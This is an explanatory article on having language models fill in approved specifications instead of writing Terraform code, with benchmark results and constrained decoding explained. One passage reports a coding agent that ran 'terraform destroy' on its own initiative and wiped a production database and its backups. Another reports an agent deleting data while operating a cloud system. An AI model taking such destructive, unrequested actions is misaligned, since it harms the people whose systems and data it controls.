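# Language models that fill in specifications instead of writing infrastructure code

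## What is infrastructure code, and what does it mean to keep a model from writing it?

Infrastructure as code is the practice of describing servers, networks, storage and permissions in text files, which a program reads to create them. Organisations that rent computing from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) use it instead of clicking through the provider's web pages. In recent years people have also begun using large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write these files from requests in plain English. In a smaller group of tools, the model instead turns the request into a short structured record, called a specification, and a program with no AI in it produces the code from parts that people have already approved.

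Before infrastructure as code, administrators set machines up by hand. *A Survey of using Large Language Models for Generating Infrastructure as Code* (Srivatsa, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, 2024) traces the change from manual setup to shell scripts, then to configuration tools that took a description of the desired result, and finally to tools made for the cloud, where a company may need fifty servers in the morning and none at night. HashiCorp's Terraform is the most widely used of these cloud tools. Its configuration files are declarative, meaning that they describe the end state and Terraform works out the steps. Terraform also keeps a state file, a record of the real infrastructure it manages, and compares the configuration files with that record to decide what to change (HashiCorp, *What is Terraform?*).

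### A private storage bucket

The following Terraform code creates a place to store a company's quarterly reports and keeps the public out of it.

```hcl
resource "aws_s3_bucket" "reports" {
  bucket = "acme-quarterly-reports"
}

resource "aws_s3_bucket_public_access_block" "reports" {
  bucket                  = aws_s3_bucket.reports.id
  block_public_acls       = true
  ignore_public_acls      = true
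  block_public_policy     = true
  restrict_public_buckets = true
}
```

Each block describes one resource for Terraform to create. The first is a bucket, a named container for files in Amazon's storage service, S3. The second is a set of four switches. A bucket can become public through an access control list (ACL), which grants access to the bucket or to a single file, or through a bucket policy, which sets rules for the whole bucket. Two of the switches refuse new public grants of either kind, and the other two override existing ones. The expression `aws_s3_bucket.reports.id` links the switches to the bucket, so Terraform creates the bucket first.

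Even this small example can go wrong in a way that hardly anyone would guess from reading the code. Each of the four switches is off if the author leaves it out, according to *BucketPublicAccessBlock* (2026), a reference page for the same resource from Pulumi, which makes a competing tool. Amazon's own default is the opposite. AWS's *Amazon S3 Block Public Access* describes the protection as enabled for all new buckets, and AWS's *Heads-Up* dates that change to April 2023. So an author who deletes the whole second block gets a protected bucket, while an author who keeps the block but forgets its last four lines turns the protection off. Turning it off does not publish anything by itself, but nothing then stops somebody from adding a public policy or ACL that does.

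Modules are the usual way to avoid learning such things again for every bucket. A module is a reusable bundle of resources with named inputs and outputs. If a company's cloud specialists have packed the two resources above into a module, a colleague needs only this:

```hcl
module "reports_bucket" {
  source  = "app.terraform.io/acme/private-bucket/aws"
  version = "2.1.0"
  name    = "acme-quarterly-reports"
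}
```

The bucket's name is the only input. The four switches are fixed at `true` inside the module, so the colleague can't change them. Public modules tend to be more permissive. The bucket module from terraform-aws-modules, a widely shared collection, has the same four switches on by default but exposes them as inputs.

Several checks can run between writing the code and creating the bucket. The command `terraform validate` tests whether the files are well formed and consistent with one another, and HashiCorp's *terraform validate command* recommends it for catching wrong attribute names and value types. It would reject `block_public_acl`, which is missing its final "s", but accept `block_public_acls = false`, which is valid Terraform.

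To catch that second mistake, somebody has to write a policy check, which automatically tests the code against a written rule. One such check, Aqua Security's *S3 Access block should block public ACL*, fails code that includes the block but leaves the switches out. Each check covers only its own rule. For example, Datadog has a similar rule for the switch that blocks public ACLs, but one of its examples of compliant code sets a neighbouring switch, `ignore_public_acls`, to `false`.

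Terraform then produces a plan, which lists what it would create, change or destroy. For the example, the plan would list two resources to add. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* states that producing a plan changes nothing. To make the changes, a user runs `terraform apply`, which shows a new plan and waits for a person to approve it unless someone has turned off the approval prompt.

### Why mistakes cost more here

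A mistake in infrastructure code can be harder to undo than a bug in a web page, which a programmer can usually fix by restoring yesterday's version. Infrastructure code changes real systems as soon as someone applies it. If it exposes a storage bucket, strangers can copy the files before anyone closes it, and closing it does not get the copies back. Terraform does not automatically undo an apply that fails halfway, according to HashiCorp's *Apply Terraform configuration*. HashiCorp's *Terraform Rollback and Infrastructure Recovery Best Practices* tells administrators to restore the old configuration or recover an earlier state themselves. If a database was deleted, restoring its configuration creates a new, empty database.

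In February 2026 this happened to Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who runs a platform for online courses. Fortune (2026) reported the case as one of a growing number of errors in AI-assisted development, and Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, described it in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up a second website. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he had put it in the same Terraform setup as the course platform, although the agent had advised him to keep them apart. He had changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as absent and began to rebuild it all. He noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the run. While the agent was removing the duplicates, he copied the old state file across. The agent unpacked it and then, on the grounds that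 this would be cleaner, ran `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything the state file lists.

The deletion removed the network, the load balancers, the database with two and a half years of students' work, and the automatic backups. Grigorev rebuilt most of the infrastructure from code fairly quickly. He got the data back only because AWS found a copy that he could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

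The incident shows how much damage a mistake can do, but it is poor evidence about who should write the code. By Grigorev's account, the trouble came from a misplaced file and an agent with permission to run commands, and better code for the bucket or database would not have prevented the loss. So he no longer lets the agent execute anything, and he reads every plan and runs every destructive command himself.

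### The pattern in three parts

The pattern described here keeps infrastructure code despite these problems, because people can inspect and test code before anything happens. An alternative would be to let an agent operate the cloud directly, without code. A practitioner writing on the site Infrastructure as Code tried this with a small personal system. The agent needed several attempts to find working commands, deleted data and settings along the way, and, when asked for a minor change, replaced a solid implementation with a slower and less reliable one. The pattern instead moves the model to a step before the code, and it has three parts.

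1. **The extraction step.** A language model reads what a person has asked for and turns it into field values. This is the only place where a model takes part.
2. **The specification.** The values go into a structured record with a fixed set of fields, which a person can read and a program can check.
3. **The renderer and the approved modules.** A conventional program turns the specification into code, using only modules or templates that people have reviewed, tested and fixed at a version.

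For the bucket, someone might type "we need somewhere to keep the quarterly reports, in Frankfurt, for production", and the specification could be as short as this:

```json
{
  "blueprint": "private-bucket",
  "name": "acme-quarterly-reports",
  "region": "eu-central-1",
  "environment": "prod"
}
```

The specification has no field for public access, so a model that misreads the request can pick the wrong region or a poor name, but it cannot make the bucket public.

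infra-x, a small open-source tool, works in nearly this way. People write its blueprints, recipes that state which resources a system consists of and which inputs may vary. The user picks a blueprint on the command line, the model supplies values such as the service name, region and size, and a renderer writes the Terraform files. The tool also runs with the model switched off, in which case it renders the blueprint's default values, so the code plainly does not depend on the model for its structure. Its makers promise that every blueprint passes `terraform validate`, and they run that command on each one as part of their tests. That is a modest promise, given how much validate lets through. The catalogue is modest too, at five blueprints, and the only account of how well the tool works is the makers' own.

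The table compares the pattern with the two more common arrangements.

| | Model writes the code | Model writes the code, checks follow | Model fills in a specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model produces | Terraform files | Terraform files | A few field values |
| Who chooses resources and permissions | The model | The model, within the limits of the checks | The people who wrote the modules |
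| What can stop a mistake | A person reading the code or the plan | Validate, policy checks, then a person | The fixed fields, then the same checks and a person |
| Mistakes that remain | Any kind | Faults for which nobody wrote a check | Wrong but permitted values; faults in the modules |
| What a user can ask for | Anything | Anything | Only what the modules cover |

The middle arrangement is the most serious alternative. HashiCorp argues that AI has moved the bottleneck from writing code to verifying and approving it, and sells products for that stage. But somebody has to foresee each fault. In *Shift Left, Then Stack Deep*, a practitioner, sumantthakur, lists faults in generated code that passed `validate`. These included networks with route tables but no routes, roles with no permissions attached, and references to logs that did not exist. His team began by writing programs to repair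 the model's output, one kind of fault at a time, which he came to call whack-a-mole. With approved modules, people do that work once, in advance, and for far fewer cases. The last row of the table shows the drawback of using them.

Another motive, besides safety, is consistency. In *Why I stopped letting LLMs write my Terraform*, Teplitsky describes building landing zones, the base layer of accounts, networks and rules that a company sets up before putting anything else in the cloud. He found a language model very good at gathering the hundreds of parameters from scattered standards and manuals. But when he also had it write the Terraform, every change in a parameter gave him a different landing zone, and he did not want to explain to his boss why one small request had produced a new design. He kept using the model for the parameters and had templates and a generator program produce the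 Terraform instead.

### Where the idea comes from

Most of the pattern is older than language models. Companies have long run internal service catalogues, where an employee fills in a form to order a standard database or server and a script sets it up. Terraform's private registries, where specialists publish modules for their colleagues, serve much the same purpose, and HashiCorp's *Modules overview* presents them as a way to standardise how an organisation sets up its infrastructure. The fields of the order form are already a specification. A language model removes the need to find the right form or understand its fields.

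The other precursor is the practice of having a model state a problem and a conventional program solve it. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples. In text-to-SQL systems, a model translates a question into a database query, and the database runs it. In LLM+P, from 2023, a model translates a task into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, and a classical planner finds the sequence of actions. LLM+P is the closer precursor because a text-to-SQL model still writes the code that runs, even if only a line or two.

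Infracopilot, a 2023 tool described by Srivatsa and colleagues, applied the idea to infrastructure almost at once. Language models extract what the user wants, another component confirms or corrects it and stores it as JSON, and a conventional engine called Klotho generates the architecture, including the networks and permission rules.

The name "compiled AI" is more recent and fits less exactly. In 2026, Trooskens and colleagues defined it by three properties: the model runs once, when the system is built; it has no part after that in deciding which step comes next; and everything it made must pass several stages of tests before use. Their model writes code, in functions of 20 to 50 lines that fit into tested templates. In the pattern described here, the model writes no code but runs again for every new request. Both designs keep the model out of the step that must produce the same result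 every time. Teplitsky also calls his own system compiled AI, and it is closer to the 2026 definition because he had a model write the templates and the generator.

### Deterministic does not mean correct

A program is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output. The renderer has this property, and makers of such tools advertise it, sometimes in a tone that suggests the output must therefore be right. The two are separate, and Trooskens and colleagues measure them separately. For determinism they propose running a system 1,000 times on identical input and computing the entropy of the results,

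$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of runs that gave output $i$. If all 1,000 runs agree, $H$ is zero. If 900 give one result and 100 another, it is about 0.47 bits. Nothing in the formula refers to what anyone wanted. A renderer whose bucket template had all four switches off would score a perfect zero and turn off the protection 1,000 times out of 1,000. `terraform destroy` also did exactly its job in the alexeyondata incident, on the wrong list.

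The whole system isn't deterministic either, because a language model still does the extraction. Trooskens and colleagues cite work in which models' accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs even at temperature zero, the setting meant to make their output repeatable. Two people who type the same sentence may get different specifications, and the renderer will turn each into the code it specifies. But because the renderer is deterministic, someone can check and approve a specification knowing that the same version of the renderer and modules will produce the same code from it next month.

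## How often is infrastructure code wrong when a model writes it directly?

Preparing approved modules and a renderer takes a lot of work, which is only worthwhile if models often make mistakes when they write the code themselves. They do, though how often depends on the test. In *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Jouini (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 186 Terraform tasks, and the model's first attempt was acceptable in 62.4% of them. In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026) ran the same model's code through a strict security scanner. Only 2 of 146 configurations passed, even though the prompts had listed the scanner's rules.

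### Valid, plannable, secure and correct

The two results are so far apart because they come from different tests. Generated code can pass or fail at least four.

| Test | What passing means | How the bucket for quarterly reports could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | `terraform validate` accepts the files: they parse, and every argument in them exists | `block_public_acl`, without its final "s" |
| Plannable | Terraform can work out what to create | The bucket's name is a variable, and nobody gave it a value |
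| Secure | The code breaks none of a chosen set of policy checks | `block_public_acls = false` |
| Correct | The code does what the person asked | The bucket is private, but in Ireland instead of Frankfurt |

Standard tools can run the first three tests on any code. The fourth requires someone to write down what a correct answer contains for each task, so fewer studies include it.

Passing an early test is weak evidence that a file will pass later ones. In *IaC-Guard-V*, Chauhan (2026) had three models repair 70 faulty configuration files, 50 for Terraform and 20 for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. Every repair parsed, but on the first attempt only 32–50% removed the fault without adding another. For example, when one file left a server's disk unencrypted, Claude Sonnet 4.6 removed the server's public address. The disk was still unencrypted, but a busy reviewer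 might well accept the change because it looks like a sensible security fix. When Chauhan gave the models the scanner's findings and two more attempts, the success rate rose to 68–92%.

### Valid code and plans

Vargas and colleagues tested seven models on 17 scenarios with storage buckets, encryption keys and private networks on AWS. They used two styles of prompt and three levels of security instruction, and ran each combination five times, so every model produced 510 configurations.

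GPT-5.4 had the highest validity rate, at 85.3%. Terraform could produce a plan for 73.1% of those valid configurations, or 62% of all GPT-5.4's output. The model that the paper calls Claude Opus 4 produced fewer valid configurations, but Terraform could plan a larger share of them, which brought its overall rate to 71%. The paper lists its endpoint as `claude-opus-4-5`, which suggests that it was the later Claude Opus 4.5. The four smaller open models had validity rates from 21.2% to 77.8%.

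Most of the plan failures came from the test's setup. Of the 413 failures across all the models, 346 occurred because the code declared a variable but gave it no value. A person running the code could have typed in the missing value, and people who write Terraform modules leave out values on purpose when they want the module's user to supply them. Half of the prompts contained an example written this way, and the models copied its structure. The share of GPT-5.4's valid configurations that yielded a plan was 84% without the example and 62% with it. In Jouini's test, where the prompts had no example, the figure was 91%.

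The validation failures are real mistakes, and they differ by model. GPT-5.4 and the Claude model mostly referred to resources they had never declared. GPT-5.4 also wrote circular code, in which an encryption key depended on a log and the log depended on the key, so Terraform could create neither first. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to use settings from older versions of the AWS provider, the plug-in Terraform uses to connect to AWS. The provider changes several times a year, so a model's training data goes out of date.

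Larger systems are harder to get right. Shaw (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested models on 100 tasks in four infrastructure languages, including 40 whole architectures for which the models wrote about fifty resources each. Of the files from the leading models, 27–35% were valid. The 85% for GPT-5.4 came from much smaller tasks and would be a poor guide to results on a complete system.

### Security depends on what the prompt mentions

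Vargas and colleagues tested three levels of instruction. The lowest gave only the task. The middle added general advice, such as encrypting data and blocking public access. The highest listed the rules of two scanners, Trivy and Checkov, by number, with the settings that each rule requires. Both scanners then examined the valid code. A configuration passed Trivy if it had no finding of medium severity or worse, and it passed Checkov only if it failed no check.

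The table shows how many configurations passed. The last column gives the share that passed at the highest level, the only level for which Vargas and colleagues report percentages.

| Model | Scanner | Task only | General advice | Rules listed | Share at the last level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Trivy | 4 | 105 | 124 | 92.5% |
| | Checkov | 0 | 4 | 31 | 23.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Trivy | 5 | 78 | 84 | 79.2% |
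| | Checkov | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | Trivy | 2 | 51 | 24 | 16.4% |
| | Checkov | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.4% |
| WizardCoder-33B (open) | Trivy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8% |
| | Checkov | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The "task only" column matters most for ordinary use, because someone who needs a place to store quarterly reports will not list scanner rules in the request. Almost nothing in that column passed. General advice greatly improved the results of the Claude and Gemini models, so they could evidently write safer code but did not do so unasked. GPT-5.4 did worse when the instructions became more detailed. It produced more elaborate arrangements of keys and logs, and Trivy could not resolve the links between them.

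The Checkov results look worse than they are, because even a score of zero can include files that are not dangerous. At the highest level, the most common failures were buckets that did not send event notifications (583 findings) and buckets that did not copy their contents to a second region (534). The private bucket in the previous section would fail both checks, but neither omission gives outsiders access to it. On Trivy, which is the fairer measure here, results ranged from almost no passes to almost no failures, depending on the model and prompt.

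### Do people write safer code?

Scanners flag a good deal of human code too, so counts for models alone cannot show whether using a model makes things worse. Shaw addressed this by running the same three scanners (Checkov, Trivy and a third called KICS) on 1,196 generated files and 634 templates written by people. The generated files came from 12 configurations: nine models, plus three variants with different reasoning settings. The measure is a density,

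$$d = \frac{\text{number of findings}}{\text{number of resources in the file}}.$$

This density depends strongly on file size. Among the human templates, it was 4.51 for files with one resource and 1.10 for files with twenty or more. A model that wrote as safely as a person, but in much smaller files, could therefore seem four times worse. To avoid this, Shaw compared generated files only with human files that had about the same number of resources, then averaged over the size groups. Each of the 12 configurations had between 3.21 and 3.87 times the human density of findings.

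The ratio of model to human density was much higher in small files than in large ones. It was 4.9 for files with one resource, 2.4 for files with two, and around 2 for files with three to twenty. Above twenty it was 1.4, a difference that could be chance. Only the one-resource files exceed 2.4, so they must be the main reason the average is above 3. Shaw points out that people are also least likely to review these files carefully, since five lines for a bucket look obviously right.

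The comparison's main weakness is its prompts. Of the 100 tasks, 52 asked for something insecure, such as a server with a public address and an open port for remote login, so a model that followed the request would produce findings. Shaw's first version described the prompts as neutral, but Shaw corrected the paper after Chauhan audited the published data and counted 49 such prompts. With those prompts excluded, the models' configurations still had 2.40 to 3.87 times the density of findings in human-written ones by Shaw's classification of the prompts, and 2.48 to 4.21 times by Chauhan's.

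The data cannot show how models behave when a prompt doesn't mention security at all. Shaw counted only 15 such prompts and Chauhan only 10, and the ratio for them was 4.01 or 2.50 depending on who sorted them. The human-written templates are also an imperfect comparison, because they came from three public repositories, many were teaching examples, and none were written for the tasks the models were given.

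The headline figure may also contain a counting error. Shaw's program found an average of 0.90 resources in the generated files for CloudFormation, Amazon's own infrastructure language. This is plainly too few, and Shaw warns against comparing languages for this reason. But if the program counts only one resource in a file that has several, it also puts that file in the one-resource group with a density that is too high. That would exaggerate the gap in the group where it is largest. The direction of Shaw's result is fairly convincing, but the "three and a half times worse" figure is too uncertain to use for planning.

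Evidence from real projects shows less of a difference, though it addresses a different question. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) compares 2,645 pairs of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared project, from the same repositories. One change in each pair carried traces of an AI agent and the other did not. About 10% of each group introduced a configuration likely to waste resources, such as a fixed number of servers that never scales down. One of the most common faults was keeping Terraform's state file on a local disk, which is also how Grigorev's trouble with the deleted database began.

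These figures measure waste and don't cover open ports or public buckets. The developers may also have corrected an agent's code before proposing it, which would make the figures a poor measure of the model alone. Project maintainers were 8.4 percentage points less likely to accept a change openly labelled as coming from an agent than a human change of the same type in the same repository.

### Code that works and is still wrong

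Unlike Shaw or Vargas and colleagues, Jouini tested whether the code did what the prompt requested. The test used an updated version of the IaC-Eval benchmark, in which every task has a hand-written check on the finished plan. Of GPT-5.4's 186 answers, 28 failed `terraform validate`, another 14 failed to produce a plan, and 28 more produced a plan that failed the check. Judging by these checks, about one in five of the 144 finished plans was for the wrong thing.

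The older GPT-4o had fewer failures of this last kind, 18, but only because so much of its code had already failed earlier tests. Its answers were invalid in 76 cases. As models improve, more of their code passes the early tests, and a larger share of the remaining errors are ones that no Terraform command can detect.

Some of the failures, however, are caused by the checks. Jouini let GPT-4o consult the documentation and retry up to three times after seeing error messages, which raised its score from 41.4% to 84.4%. Fourteen answers still failed on intent. When Jouini put the text of the checks into the prompt, 11 of those failures disappeared, because the checks had required things the task never stated, such as a bucket being named "example". The other three came from faults in the benchmark. So hardly any of the 14 were clear mistakes by the model. Jouini did not repeat the experiment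 with GPT-5.4, so it is unknown how many of its 28 failures would remain.

Permissions were the most difficult. On the 25 tasks about who may access what, GPT-4o succeeded 56% of the time with lookup and retries, and 72% when it could read the checks. This is worrying because a wrong permission can go unnoticed for a long time in a system that otherwise works.

### Older benchmarks and newer models

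Papers on this subject still quote a low score from IaC-Eval (Kon and colleagues, 2024), in which GPT-4 solved 19.36% of 458 Terraform tasks, against 86.6% on a set of Python problems. Faults in the benchmark account for part of the result. In *IaC Generation with LLMs*, Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025) found that only 59% of IaC-Eval's reference solutions could produce a plan, and they had to correct 117 of the 458 intent checks. GPT-4o still solved only 27.1% of the repaired version, so models of that period were poor at writing infrastructure code.

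None of the results so far involve creating any infrastructure, and a good plan can still fail when someone applies it, for example because another customer already has the bucket's name. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, deployed generated CloudFormation templates to AWS, and 42.7% of those with correct syntax failed to deploy. The models were from 2024 and early 2025, and today's would surely do better, but when reading scores based on plans, it is easy to forget that code that looks right may not deploy.

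Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues presented SWE-InfraBench at NeurIPS in 2025, though the paper only appeared online in June 2026. The benchmark contains 100 changes to existing projects, written with an Amazon kit that lets people define infrastructure in ordinary programming languages. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, got 34% right. It reached 64% with a second attempt after seeing detailed test output, but Tarasova and colleagues caution that this output sometimes revealed the expected values.

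As of early December 2026, there are no known results for GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5 on writing infrastructure code. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has a live leaderboard, but it covers agents that manage infrastructure more broadly. The closest hint is from general programming, where Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that the model scored 65.5% on a set of software tasks, compared with 45.3% for Anthropic's previous best. If models have improved at a roughly similar pace on infrastructure code, the newest ones fail less often than the rates above suggest.

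### What a renderer would remove

Nekrasov and colleagues classified 774 technical errors by GPT-4o and found that 94.5% broke Terraform's or a provider's rules about what a resource may contain. The model used an argument that wasn't allowed there in 326 cases, omitted a required one in 140, and invented a resource type in 44. A renderer would eliminate nearly all of these errors if people have tested its modules with a fixed version of the provider, because nobody writes the arguments anew each time. It would also eliminate undeclared resources and circular links. However, other methods are already reducing these errors. In Jouini's test, lookup and retries reduced GPT-4o's invalid answers from 76 to 8.

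The case for the renderer is stronger when the prompt does not mention security. The module's authors have already made the security choices, well or badly, before anyone types a request, as with the four switches on the reports bucket. A specification with no field for an open login port would also have dealt with many of Shaw's 52 insecure prompts, though it would have blocked the occasional person who had a good reason to ask for one.

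A renderer would not eliminate the problem of missing values. It still needs a name for the bucket, so the system has to ask for one or fill in a default. A renderer also can't detect that a bucket name is taken or supply a program file that the user forgot to provide. Missing program files caused some of the failures in both Jouini's and Nekrasov's tests.

Having the model fill in a specification instead improves correctness only partly. Nekrasov and colleagues classified 42 cases in which GPT-4o's code was technically sound but did not match the request. Ten used outdated resources, which maintained modules would avoid. Twelve lacked a necessary resource, and a module that already includes the companion resources would prevent many of those omissions. In 14 the model chose the wrong kind of resource, and in 6 it chose the right kind but gave it the wrong settings. A model filling in a specification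 for a renderer could easily make the same 20 errors by choosing the wrong blueprint or entering a wrong value in a permitted field.

These are estimates from lists of errors, because there is no known test of a renderer on any of these benchmarks. Such a test would also count every request the modules do not cover as a failure. Jouini's 186 tasks range from databases to chatbot services, and infra-x has only five blueprints, so it could not attempt most of them.

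## How does a conversation become infrastructure code without the model writing any?

One of infra-x's five blueprints sets up a small web service, so the tool can handle a request such as "a REST API for our todos service, production, in Europe". A REST API lets other programs read and change data over the web, in this case to-do lists. The infra-x documentation uses nearly the same example, without the region. The schema, specification and code below are constructed examples, not output from any tool. The walk-through also includes steps that the documentation does not describe, such as asking about missing values.

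### Choosing the blueprint

In infra-x, the command for this request would be:

```
infra-x generate -b aws-lambda-api \
  -p "REST API for our todos service, production, in Europe" \
  -o ./out/todos
```

The option `-b` names the blueprint, and `-p` gives the text sent to the model. The `aws-lambda-api` blueprint combines three Amazon services. API Gateway receives requests from the web, Lambda runs the program that answers them, and DynamoDB stores the data. A user who types `aws-lambda-api` has already chosen Amazon, Lambda and this kind of database. These choices aren't left to the model, but the user has to know the catalogue well enough to pick from it.

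Resourcely, a company that makes such blueprints, has experimented with letting the system make this choice as well. HashiCorp's *Terraform MCP server* describes a similar tool, a connector that gives AI agents access to a company's own modules, policies and settings. In one of its four uses, an agent finds approved "no-code" modules, explains what they are for and guides the user through the inputs they require. In another, the agent selects several approved modules and writes the Terraform configuration that joins them. This second use only partly follows the pattern, because the model writes some code, though far less than it would from scratch.

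If the model chooses the blueprint, that is another field with a short list of allowed values. A mistake in this field has larger consequences than a mistake in any other, such as the region, because the wrong blueprint builds a different service. The model also has to fill it in first, because the program needs the blueprint to load the schema for the remaining fields. That makes it a natural point to stop and ask the user to confirm the choice.

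### The schema and the specification

The schema for the todos service could look like this, written in JSON Schema, a common format for such definitions:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "service_name": { "type": ["string", "null"],
                      "pattern": "^[a-z][a-z0-9-]*$" },
    "environment":  { "type": ["string", "null"],
                      "enum": ["dev", "staging", "prod", null] },
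    "region":       { "type": ["string", "null"],
                      "enum": ["eu-central-1", "eu-west-1", "us-east-1", null] },
    "size":         { "type": ["string", "null"],
                      "enum": ["small", "medium", "large", null] }
  },
  "required": ["service_name", "environment", "region", "size"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

`enum` lists the allowed values. The `pattern` limits the service name to lower-case letters, digits and hyphens, and requires it to start with a letter. The last line forbids any other field, so the model cannot add a permission or a public address.

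Every field must appear, but any field can be `null`, meaning that the request doesn't determine its value. Without `null`, the model would have to write a region even if nobody had mentioned one. OpenAI's developer guide, *Structured outputs*, recommends this because the company's service requires every field. The guide also warns that a model will try to follow the schema even when the input is unrelated to it, and may invent values as a result.

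The model receives the request, the schema and an instruction to use `null` for anything the request leaves open. A good answer would be:

```json
{
  "service_name": "todos",
  "environment": "prod",
  "region": null,
  "size": null
}
```

The region is `null` because "in Europe" fits both Frankfurt (`eu-central-1`) and Ireland (`eu-west-1`). The size is `null` because the user didn't mention it. A model might have guessed `eu-central-1` instead, and the schema would also have accepted that.

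### How constrained decoding works

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one. Constrained decoding changes the probabilities before the software picks. In OpenAI's version, described in *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), the software first converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what may follow what. After each token, it works out which tokens the grammar allows next and sets the probability of all the others to zero.

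After the model writes the opening quotation mark in the `environment` field, three values are possible. Because the user wrote "production", the model may well assign a high probability to that word, even though it is not one of the three. The probabilities in this table are invented, and each word counts as one token to keep the example short.

| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed? | Probability after masking |
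|---|---|---|---|
| `production` | 0.60 | No | 0 |
| `prod` | 0.30 | Yes | 0.91 |
| `staging` | 0.02 | Yes | 0.06 |
| `dev` | 0.01 | Yes | 0.03 |
| All others | 0.07 | No | 0 |

The allowed tokens together had a probability of only 0.33, so the software divides each by 0.33 to make them add up to one again. In general, if $p(t)$ is the model's probability for token $t$ and $A$ is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability is

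$$q(t) = \frac{p(t)}{Z} \quad \text{for } t \in A, \qquad Z = \sum_{t \in A} p(t).$$

Once the model has written `prod`, the grammar allows only the closing quotation mark, so the model cannot extend it to `production`.

Here the mask corrected the spelling and kept the meaning, but it can also change the meaning. Suppose the user had asked for Stockholm, whose region, `eu-north-1`, is not on the blueprint's list. After `"eu-`, the model might give `north` a probability of 0.95, `central` 0.03 and `west` 0.02. The mask removes `north` and scales the other two up to 0.60 and 0.40, so the specification will name Frankfurt or Ireland. The right answer was `null`, but the model could only have chosen it before the opening quotation mark, because `null` is written without one.

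The quantity $Z$ measures how far the mask pushed the model from what it would otherwise have written. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) credits this result to earlier work by Reddy and colleagues. The usual measure of the distance between two distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, comes out as

$$D(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_{t \in A} q(t) \log \frac{q(t)}{p(t)} = -\log Z,$$

because $q(t)/p(t)$ equals $1/Z$ for every allowed token. That is 1.6 bits for "production" and 4.3 bits for Stockholm. A developer with access to the probabilities could treat a very low $Z$ as a sign that the schema lacks what the user wanted. It would be a noisy signal, since "production" also had a fairly low $Z$ and did no harm.

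The prompt usually helps models avoid the Stockholm problem. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the guide to the same feature for Claude, the service adds an explanation of the expected format to the prompt. A model given the list of regions should write `null` from the start because Stockholm is missing, though the mask doesn't force it to.

### What constraining the output improves

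Constrained decoding is very effective at making a model's output follow a schema. In August 2024, OpenAI reported results from its own test of complicated schemas. A GPT-4 model from 2023 followed the schema less than 40% of the time, a GPT-4o model trained specifically for the task followed it 93% of the time, and adding constrained decoding raised that to 100%.

Constraining a model's output improves the format much more than the values. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measures both on a benchmark of function calls, where a model has to name a function and fill in its arguments, much like filling in a specification. Models from the Llama and Mistral families already produced valid calls every time, and constraining them did not change the share of correct calls. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, constraints raised the share of valid calls by 15.5 percentage points but the share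 of correct calls by only 5.5.

*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) examined which mistakes disappear when five open models are constrained on 14 tasks. The models had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Four of the five broke the schema in some tasks without the constraint, and none did with it. Two models had written the prices on a receipt as text instead of numbers, and the constraint fixed that completely. But when a task called for a web search and an email, the smallest model only ever requested the search, which was valid because the schema required at least one call. Another model requested both, but the entire text of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

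Fourteen hand-made tasks are too few to estimate how often this happens, and the strongest current models are far larger. But small models matter here because infra-x runs a model on the user's own computer by default. Its documentation suggests one with 7 billion parameters so that nothing about a company's infrastructure leaves the machine.

In *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026), models with fewer than 3 billion parameters sometimes gave worse answers under a strict schema. Ray's explanation is that a small model may need to write out intermediate steps, and the schema leaves no room for them. Services for larger models can avoid this problem. Anthropic says Claude's grammar applies only to the final answer, so the model can reason freely before it starts on the JSON.

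A model that understands the task and keeps to the format still has to choose among the permitted values. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) includes a case in which every value on a list was valid and the model picked the wrong one. A mask could have prevented this only if the right value had been known in advance. Similarly, if a region field accepts both Frankfurt and Ireland, a mask that enforces the format cannot stop the model from choosing the wrong one.

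### Why the schema should be small

In *Using a Feedback Loop for LLM-based Infrastructure as Code Generation*, Palavalli and Santolucito (2024) considered holding a model to a schema for everything CloudFormation offers, without blueprints. They rejected the idea because the complete schema runs to more than 200,000 lines and uses features that OpenAI's structured output did not support. Instead, they sent error messages back to the model, and the number of errors stopped falling after about five rounds.

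The limits are still well below that size. OpenAI now accepts up to 5,000 fields, ten levels of nesting and 1,000 listed values in a schema. Anthropic allows 24 optional fields and 16 fields that accept more than one type, and it rejects any schema that takes longer than 180 seconds to convert into a grammar. In a Google forum post titled *Please document allowed schema complexity*, a developer quotes Google's guide as saying only that the service may reject very large or deeply nested schemas.

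The limit on optional fields is low because each one may be present or absent, so $n$ of them give $2^n$ combinations, and 24 give about 16.8 million. The four switches on the quarterly reports bucket are all optional in Terraform, so that one small resource would use four of the 24 optional fields Anthropic allows. The schema for the todos service has no fields that can be left out, but its four fields that accept `null` count toward the limit of 16 fields with more than one type.

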